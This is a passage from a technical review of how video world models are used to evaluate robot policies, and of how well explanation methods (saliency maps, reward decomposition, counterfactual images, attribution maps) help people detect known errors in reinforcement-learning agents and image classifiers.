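The researchers then tried scenes unlike the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They rebuilt these scenes with real objects and ran five of the policies in both versions. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. Real success rates broadly matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.86. If that correlation was calculated from only four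 points, one for each kind of change, it is modest evidence, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 14% of the time.

The videos also suggested why the policy failed, which a success rate alone wouldn't have shown. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot went for a banana, an object it had seen in training.

Choromanski and colleagues also looked for dangerous behaviour in edited scenes. In one video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. The real robot did the same when the team rebuilt the scenes with props. The simulator can therefore expose real faults without putting anyone at risk. However, the team reports only examples, so we don't know what share of the predicted dangers turned out to be real.

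The main weakness they list is contact between objects, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. They also want episodes of a minute or more, which are harder because errors compound over a long rollout.

### Right order, wrong success rates

Suppose a video model evaluates four policies.

| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
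|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The predicted order is right, and the correlation is a perfect 1 because each predicted rate is 0.40 plus half the real one. But every prediction is too high, by an average of 20 percentage points. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best of the four, but someone who requires a 60% success rate before using a robot would wrongly accept C.

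Many studies report the correlation together with a measure of ranking, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). When the model puts two policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order, the violation $v_{ij}$ is the difference between their real success rates, and otherwise it is zero. The measure takes each policy's worst violation and averages over the $n$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j v_{ij}$$

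The MMRV is 0 in the example. If the model had given A a rate of 0.60, A would have ranked above B, whose real rate is 0.20 higher. A and B would each have had a worst violation of 0.20, making the MMRV 0.10, and the correlation would have dropped to 0.83.

In the Veo study, the MMRV for the kinds of change was 0.06, so the predicted order wasn't fully correct. With four conditions, one swapped pair with real success rates 12 percentage points apart would give that value.

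Both measures depend on the policies in the test as well as on the video model. Very good and very bad policies are easy to rank against each other. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the video.

### WorldGym and unfamiliar actions

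An experiment in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) shows how large that problem can be. The researchers built an early version of the system now called WorldGym, in which the AI model GPT-4o judges whether the robot succeeded. They first had the system imitate LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator where the true success rates are easy to measure.

The tested policy, OpenVLA, had produced some of the video model's training data, so its actions were similar to those in that data. The researchers then added random noise to its actions to make them unlike the training data.

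| Policy | Tasks | True success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.1 | all | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.2 | all | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.5 | all | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the video model ranks the four task sets correctly, and also the three noise levels. But it does not rank correctly between the two groups. Without noise, OpenVLA averages 0.67 in LIBERO and 0.42 in the video model. With a little noise, it averages 0.09 in LIBERO and 0.50 in the video model, so the video model ranks a nearly useless policy above a working one. The 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15, so the reversal could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an overestimate of 0.41.

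The researchers conclude that the model is more likely to wrongly predict success when the actions are unfamiliar. MuZero's models were also least accurate for unlikely actions.

Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues' *WorldGym* (2026) tests policies for real robots. It reports that predicted success rates correlate highly with real ones and put different policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints in the same order. A third-party summary, Papernotes' *WorldGym*, gives figures for 17 tasks with ten trials each. The real success rates were 70.6% for the policy OpenVLA (67.4% predicted), 20.0% for Octo (23.8% predicted) and 18.5% for RT-1-X (15.5% predicted).

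These averages are close, but the correlation across individual tasks was only 0.78, so errors on single tasks partly cancel in the averages. The correct ranking of Octo and RT-1-X is also little evidence of accuracy, because their real success rates differ by 1.5 points and, with 170 trials each, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points.

### Grasps that never happened

Veo's predicted success rates were too low, but both video models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tended to make tasks easier than they really were. The comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy, so the real success rates are rough estimates.

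*DreamTrue* (2026) traces such overestimates to failed grasps that the video turns into successes. Four policies supplied 240 action sequences for three two-armed tasks, and people judged the generated videos without relying on the simulator's own record of what had happened. For the standard video model, the best-fitting line was

$$\text{predicted} = 0.919 \times \text{real} + 0.087$$

which turns a real success rate of 10% into 18%, but one of 90% into only 91%. The worst policies therefore gain the most, because they have the most failures for the model to turn into successes.

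Extra training to make the video follow the actions more faithfully cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. The remaining errors mostly cancelled out, leaving an average bias of 0.4 points. Each combination of task, policy and difficulty had about ten sequences, so a single misjudged video shifts a success rate by about 10 points. The ground truth came from a conventional simulator, so the result doesn't show how well the model predicts real contact.

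Papers on several recent systems report much better agreement with RoboArena, a public comparison of policies on real robots. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 for eight policies, based on 4,188 rollouts. The video company Runway reports 0.95 for eight policies in its own study, *Accelerating robot policy evaluation*, in which about ten people rated each of 1,450 rollouts. Each correlation is calculated from only eight data points, one per policy, regardless of the number of rollouts.

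*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each run in the same 90 real sessions. In this test, the video model received the actions that the robot had taken in the real session. This is easier than a closed-loop test because the actions contain clues about the outcome. For example, a robot that misses a cup usually goes back and tries again. In a closed loop, if the video model wrongly showed the cup in the gripper, the policy would carry on and its actions would not reveal the mistake.

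A correct success rate can also hide errors that cancel, such as ten invented grasps and ten invented drops. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared success rates over 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy and found a correlation of 0.88. To check for errors that cancel, people also labelled how the attempts failed, to see whether the same kinds of failure occurred in the real and simulated trials.

### What automatic scores miss

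The easiest test of a video model is to replay recorded actions and compare the generated frames with the real ones. The mean squared error averages the squared difference over all pixels. Two other common scores are SSIM, which compares local structure, and LPIPS, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the images. Quevedo and colleagues had people judge whether generated videos looked the same as the originals. All three scores had a correlation of about 0.4 with these judgments.

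The scores can miss the loss of a small object, such as the orange that disappeared in one of WorldGym's failures. An orange that covers 16 by 16 pixels takes up 0.4% of a 256 by 256 image. If it vanishes and each of its pixels changes by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error rises by only 0.001. In a sample of 128 videos, people accepted every video with an error below 0.02, but a threshold set there would not catch the missing orange.

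Quevedo and colleagues therefore also measured the error within one part of the picture. A program marks the pixels $M_t$ that belong to the robot's arm in frame $t$, and the score compares the real frame $o_t$ with the generated frame $\hat o_t$ only there:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\frac{1}{|M_t|}\sum_{i \in M_t}\left(o_t(i)-\hat o_t(i)\right)^2$$

This tests whether the video follows the actions. Another test is to start from one image and change only the actions. 1X's model generated four videos this way, in which its robot grabbed a mug, wiped a counter, stepped back or played an imaginary guitar. Quevedo and colleagues commanded a simulated gripper to move in one direction at a time and found that the video followed the commands. However, even when an arm moves exactly as commanded, the object beside it can change shape.

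That would be a failure of physical consistency, which requires objects to persist, keep their shape and move only when something moves them. Given a mask for the orange, the same formula would give an error of 0.25 instead of 0.001. But the formula needs a real video of the same actions, and in a closed loop there usually isn't one, because the policy has reacted to generated frames. A program could still count objects and flag any that appear or vanish, much as the scripts for Tug of War flagged impossible health values, though an orange passing behind the arm would cause a false alarm.

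Broader benchmarks combine several of these tests. *WorldArena 2.0* covers perceptual quality, usefulness as a training environment, and performance on simulated and real robots. It includes touch as well as vision. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) introduces WMBench, which compares seven video models on eight tasks with over 324,000 rollouts and scores them mainly on how well they predict real policy performance. *Physical Canvas* (2026) improved this kind of prediction by adding supervision on the physical state to a model's training, which raised the average correlation with real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89. The gain was large for test tubes and blocks but minimal for a Rubik's cube, where the original model already did well.

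AI judges can replace people in deciding whether an attempt succeeded, but they make mistakes too. GPT-4o recognised 81% of the successful attempts in one set of real robot videos. At that rate, a robot that succeeds in 70% of its attempts would score only 57%, even if the generated videos were perfect and the judge never passed a failure. Testing the judge on real videos also doesn't show how it handles impossible events, which occur only in generated ones.

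The judge may not even be given the frames that show these errors. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran the WorldGym test with a newer judge and, following WorldGym's released code, gave it only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each rollout. If a carrot jumps into the pot at frame 30, the last frame looks like a success. Asking the judge several times reduces random mistakes but doesn't add the missing frames. For now, someone has to watch the whole video to catch an error like this reliably, and the Veo team still used people for all its scoring.

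### Confidence for each region

If a video model marked its doubtful predictions, people would know where to look for errors. Training several models and checking where they disagree takes too much compute when each has billions of parameters. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a small network to a single video model. For each small part of each generated frame, the network estimates the probability $q$ that the prediction is accurate, meaning that its latent values lie within a chosen distance of the real video's.

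One version trains this network with the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the network's estimate of the probability that a prediction is accurate, and $y$ is 1 if the prediction was accurate and 0 if not. The average penalty is lowest when $q$ matches the true probability. If a kind of prediction is accurate 80% of the time, reporting 0.8 gives an average penalty of 0.16, and reporting 1 gives 0.20. The method then turns the probabilities into a heat map over the video, with doubtful regions in red. Unlike a saliency map, this heat map shows which parts of the video are likely to be wrong, so it can be checked against a real recording.

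Mei and colleagues compared the estimates with real recordings of a robot arm that the model hadn't trained on. They sorted the predictions into groups $B_m$ by stated confidence and measured the expected calibration error:

$$\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\right|$$

The error was low for all three versions of the method. In the examples shown, the red regions cover a green object that appears in the gripper, a carrot that comes from nowhere and a soft toy that changes colour.

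The map can have a low calibration error and still miss such mistakes. If 95% of the regions are accurate, mostly because they show an unchanging background, a network that outputs 0.95 everywhere has a calibration error of zero but flags no errors. A better test is whether confidence falls as error grows. The correlation between the two was −0.373 for the version with a fixed error threshold and −0.172 for the version that lets the user choose one. Both are statistically significant, but even the stronger one accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The third version had a positive correlation until the researchers excluded the largest errors, for which it had few training examples.

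They also recorded 50 real trajectories under unfamiliar conditions, ten each for changes to the background, lighting, clutter, target object and gripper. The maps they show from these tests mark the regions where the video went wrong, such as the area around a toy skeleton. But the method's theoretical guarantee covers only situations like those in the training data. The network may also fail to keep marking a doubtful region over time, because the model uses only a limited number of past frames. Some red regions aren't errors, such as the area hidden behind the robot's arm, where several outcomes are possible.

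Discarding doubtful rollouts could make the estimated success rate less accurate. Suppose 40 of 100 rollouts should succeed, and the map flags 30 that involve difficult contact, of which only 5 should succeed. The remaining 70 contain 35 successes, so the estimate rises from 40% to 50%, even if every remaining video is correct. Watching the flagged videos may reveal that a carrot appeared from nowhere, but testers would need another trial on the robot to find out whether it would have picked up a real carrot.

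## Tests that compare methods on errors known in advance

Researchers have mostly tried these methods on different agents, with different users and different errors, so readers can't rank the methods by their published figures. Khanna and colleagues' reviewers found 23% of the ten errors in their search trees, while 68% of the students in Greydanus and colleagues' survey identified the hint pixels once they had saliency maps. But the students had only one flaw to find, and it was conspicuous.

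### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should test every method on the same agent and list of known errors. It should assign users to groups at random, so that the groups have similar experience, and give every group the same amount of time. One group should work without any explanation, because people can find some flaws just by watching the agent play. If 60% of that group can pick out a flawed agent from a video, and 65% of another group can do it with a saliency map, the map has added only 5 percentage points.

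The test also needs cases without errors, to measure false alarms. Suppose 5 agents in 100 have a serious flaw, and the users of a method reject 90% of the flawed agents and 20% of the sound ones. They will reject 4 or 5 flawed agents and 19 sound ones, so only about a fifth of their rejections are right. Researchers who tested only flawed agents would measure the 90% but not the 20%.

The scoring also shouldn't depend on the format of one explanation, as it did when Khanna and colleagues gave points for marking places in the search tree.

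### Saliency maps against reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared two types of explanation on a single agent. This was the 124-person experiment that preceded the Oregon State group's work on search trees. The agent controls a tank in a simple strategy game and, at each decision, attacks one of four objects around it. Instead of one Q-value per action, it learned six, one for each type of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly ones. Their sum decides the action:

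$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Reward decomposition splits an action's predicted value into one part for each type of reward, and a bar chart can show the parts for every action. A reader can then spot errors that the total would hide. Suppose an agent rates an attack at 60, made up of +120 for damage to enemies and −60 for damage to friends. If friends are harmed only when the agent attacks them, and it never does, the −60 must be wrong.

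The participants had no training in computer science or AI. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric.

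People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), and Anderson and colleagues report that both were needed for this improvement. When they pooled the groups, the evidence was stronger for the reward bars (p = 0.012) than for the saliency maps (p = 0.086). They assigned whole sessions, rather than individuals, to groups, so any differences between sessions would make these results less certain than they look.

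No group's predictions were clearly the best. At three of the decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

The experiment had no list of known errors, but some participants found a real one. The agent appeared never to attack a friend when it had another target, yet its Q-values predicted heavy losses from damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the training method, SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent follows during training. That policy included random exploration, so the agent sometimes attacked friends. The agent stopped exploring after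 training, so the estimates no longer matched its behavior.

This is a value error that arose in ordinary training. Eight people pointed it out, all of whom had seen the reward bars. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly one in eight of the people with the bars pointed it out. The people without them could hardly have found it, since a saliency map doesn't show the predicted losses.

### Reward bars with policy summaries

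An explanation of one decision helps only if someone picks a decision worth examining. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, a program that chooses a few important states from many recorded games. In its basic version, the importance of a state is

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

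so it selects states where the agent's own estimates say that the choice matters a lot, and it can miss a danger that the value function overlooks.

One online study had 127 participants and used a highway driving game, and another had 159 participants and used Pac-Man. Participants in each study were split into four groups, which saw states chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. The agents had been trained with different rewards, and participants had to work out what each agent preferred, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane.

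Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall. Adding it may have helped when two of an agent's preferences were close. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People shown the bars with HIGHLIGHTS judged this agent correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random states, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% for random states alone. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%.

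The groups with bars saw still images and the others saw videos, so the bars weren't the only difference. The task also favored the bars, which nearly show the answer. In Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which are the numbers the bars show. If an agent greatly overrated the reward for eating ghosts, the error would be in both the bars and the answer key, and a person who read the bars correctly would get full marks without noticing it.

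Reward decomposition also requires the agent to learn a separate Q-value for each type of reward during training, so an examiner can't produce the bars for a trained agent that learned only total Q-values.

### Counterfactual images of a flawed agent

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at rows of approaching aliens, and deliberately gave one agent a flaw. They masked the part of the screen that contains the ship, so this agent couldn't see its own position. The other agent trained normally. The two had almost the same average score, and people couldn't reliably tell them apart by watching.

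The explanation was a counterfactual image, a slightly altered screen on which the agent is supposed to choose a different action. Thirty people saw images generated by a neural network. Another 30 saw real frames, taken from 25 million recorded ones. Each real frame was the one closest to the original, by the agent's internal measure, among those where the agent had acted differently.

All 60 participants first watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied ten explanations per agent, marked which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their own answers, and again said which agent was malfunctioning.

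| Answer | Generated images: before | after | Real frames: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed agent (correct) | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

With the generated images, 18 of the 30 also worked out that the agent couldn't see its ship. Nobody had guessed this from the videos, although the ship was one of only four options. The real frames didn't help, because the closest one often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways. One passage of the paper says they helped significantly, but the paper's counts show a fall, which could be due to chance. The group that saw real frames is a useful control, since its members also got a second look at the question and didn't improve.

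Two features of the design may have made the task easier. Participants knew that exactly one agent was faulty, so the study doesn't measure how often people would reject a sound agent. Olson and colleagues also used a stronger setting to generate the flawed agent's images, to make the changes more visible, so those images could have looked different for reasons other than the flaw.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, later fed images made by this method back into the same two agents. Only 18% of them made the normal agent choose the intended action, and 17% did so for the flawed one. With their own method, the figures were 70% and 53%. (The agents normally see four successive frames, and this test repeated one image four times, which removes all motion and may have lowered the figures for both methods.)

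People had therefore found the flaw using images that were mostly wrong about what would change the agent's action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues suggest that the images still helped because the ship stayed in place in the flawed agent's images while other objects changed. An explanation can pass a test on one planted flaw and still be unreliable for other questions about the same agent.

They also ran a study on three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards, and included a group that got no explanations. For each agent, people had to name the object that mattered most to its strategy. They averaged 0.80 out of three points without counterfactual images, 1.18 with the older images and 1.65 with the new ones. But neither type of image helped people choose the agent that would score more points or survive longer.

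The gain in the first task may be somewhat inflated. The researchers recruited 30 people per group, then excluded those who never looked at an explanation, gave nonsensical answers or finished far too quickly. Careless people are easier to detect when there is an explanation to ignore, and these exclusions removed seven people from the group with the new images but nobody from the group without explanations. The study also shows that satisfaction is a poor substitute for a test, since people without explanations were significantly more satisfied than those with the older images, even though they scored lower.

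### Planted bugs in image classifiers

Larger tests with known errors exist for image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to a category. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 feature-attribution methods, including gradient maps and integrated gradients, on several types of deliberately planted bug.

For the first bug, every bird in the training pictures appeared against a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified 97% of pictures correctly when they contained no animal. The attribution maps marked the background. For the second bug, 10% of the training pictures had the wrong label. The maps for those pictures looked much like maps from a network trained with the right labels, so they gave little sign of the problem.

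They then asked 54 people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for sale. Everyone saw the classifiers' predictions along with attribution maps. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. People firmly rejected the networks with the other bugs, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

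A second study examined bugs that the user doesn't know to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on pictures in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background signaled one category. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to pictures the network had put in other categories. A network counted as flawed if this moved more than 85% of those pictures into the linked category, and as sound if it never moved more than 10%.

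The researchers measured false alarms by giving a sound network and a flawed one the same picture with a tag in it and comparing the two maps. If the maps are alike, a user would suspect the sound network too. Feature attribution was prone to this error. The researchers also compared maps of pictures without the tag, which are all that someone unaware of the problem would have. None of the methods reliably distinguished the two networks on these pictures.

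The user study had 200 participants, including a group that saw only predictions. When participants didn't know about the possible signals, no explanation helped them detect the flaw. When they did know, there was evidence only for concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, and it worked only for visible signals.

Atrey and colleagues had recommended saliency maps for generating hypotheses about Atari agents. These results cast doubt on that use, because the maps were better for confirming a suspected flaw than for revealing an unsuspected one. Later work still uses the planted-signal test. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses it to examine whether automatic measures of an explanation's accuracy can guide the choice of method, and identifies a variant of integrated gradients as the most promising for its planted flaw.

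The results may not carry over to value functions. The participants relied on seeing that a picture, such as one of a beagle, had the wrong label. Nobody can see that a value estimate of 0.72 should be 0.50, so people may do even worse when they examine value functions. The planted signals also occupied a definite part of the picture, but some errors in value functions do not, such as estimates that are too high everywhere or wrong about how several visible objects will interact.

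Users may find errors more easily in a readable dynamics model than in a classifier, because the model predicts a whole state that people can check against the rules of the environment, rather than just a category. An agent's errors also affect which states it visits next. Tests on classifiers can't measure the effects of this, because a classifier's answers don't change which pictures it gets.

### No head-to-head trial

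A search of arXiv up to October 2026 found no trial that compares any two of search trees, saliency maps and automatic testing on the same known errors in the same agent. In the closest experiment, by Dodge and colleagues, 22 students examined the Tug of War agent with or without its search tree, but there was no list of errors to score their reports against.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues compare results from three separate studies, with different participants and agents, of how well people understood what an agent prefers. People earned 37% of the possible points with saliency maps, 50% with counterfactual images and 60% with reward bars. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), saliency maps that highlighted whole objects were only as helpful as plain screenshots for predicting what a Pac-Man agent would do.

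The Tug of War agent would suit a trial comparing these methods. Its inputs are named quantities, so an attribution method could show how much the estimated chance of winning depends on each base's health or on the number of Marines in a lane. The search tree and the rule checker already exist. Researchers could randomly assign strategy game players to spend an hour with the tree, the attributions, both, or only the agent's actions and value estimates. Another group could spend the hour writing rules for the checker.

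All participants would examine the same decisions, including some where extensive checks had found no error. To keep the scoring neutral, participants would report which decisions involve a bad estimate and whether it is too high or too low, and the researchers would check these reports against returns from many rollouts.

### How planted errors can mislead

The easiest way to get known errors for these tests is to plant them. But planted errors can differ from those that arise in training in ways that change which method looks best.

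Errors chosen for these tests may be easier to see than typical ones, like the nine that Khanna and colleagues exaggerated. Olson and colleagues instead chose a flaw that was hard to see on video, which left more room for an explanation to help than a randomly chosen flaw would have. They had also tried hiding other parts of the game from the agent. With half the screen hidden, the agent played only in the visible half, and when it couldn't see bullets, it spent most of the game behind the barriers. The researchers didn't use these flaws because viewers noticed them too easily.

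A planted flaw may also have no effect. When Olson and colleagues removed the barriers from the agent's view, it played as before because it had learned where they were. Their final flawed agent needed 160 million training steps, compared with 50 million for the normal one, but ended up scoring about as well. An experimenter who edits the inputs therefore has to check separately whether the agent's decisions or value estimates are wrong. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar check before they called a network flawed.

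The flaw can also be of a kind that the method is well suited to reveal. Hint pixels show up as a bright spot on a saliency map, and when an agent can't see its ship, the ship never moves in the counterfactual images. KataGo's network, by contrast, receives every stone as input and still misjudges the value of positions with rings, so there is no ignored object to find. Good results on blind agents are therefore weak evidence of how well a method would find an error like KataGo's.

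Using errors that arose in training avoids some of these problems, but someone has to find the errors first, and how they do so affects which methods score well. A script that checks health values will list errors that are visible in a search tree, so the tree will do well. A list of positions where a trained opponent wins will favour automatic search. An experimenter could draw the list from several methods and report recall separately for the errors each contributed. Measuring returns from randomly chosen states would add value errors that no explanation method had selected, though it would miss most of the rare ones.
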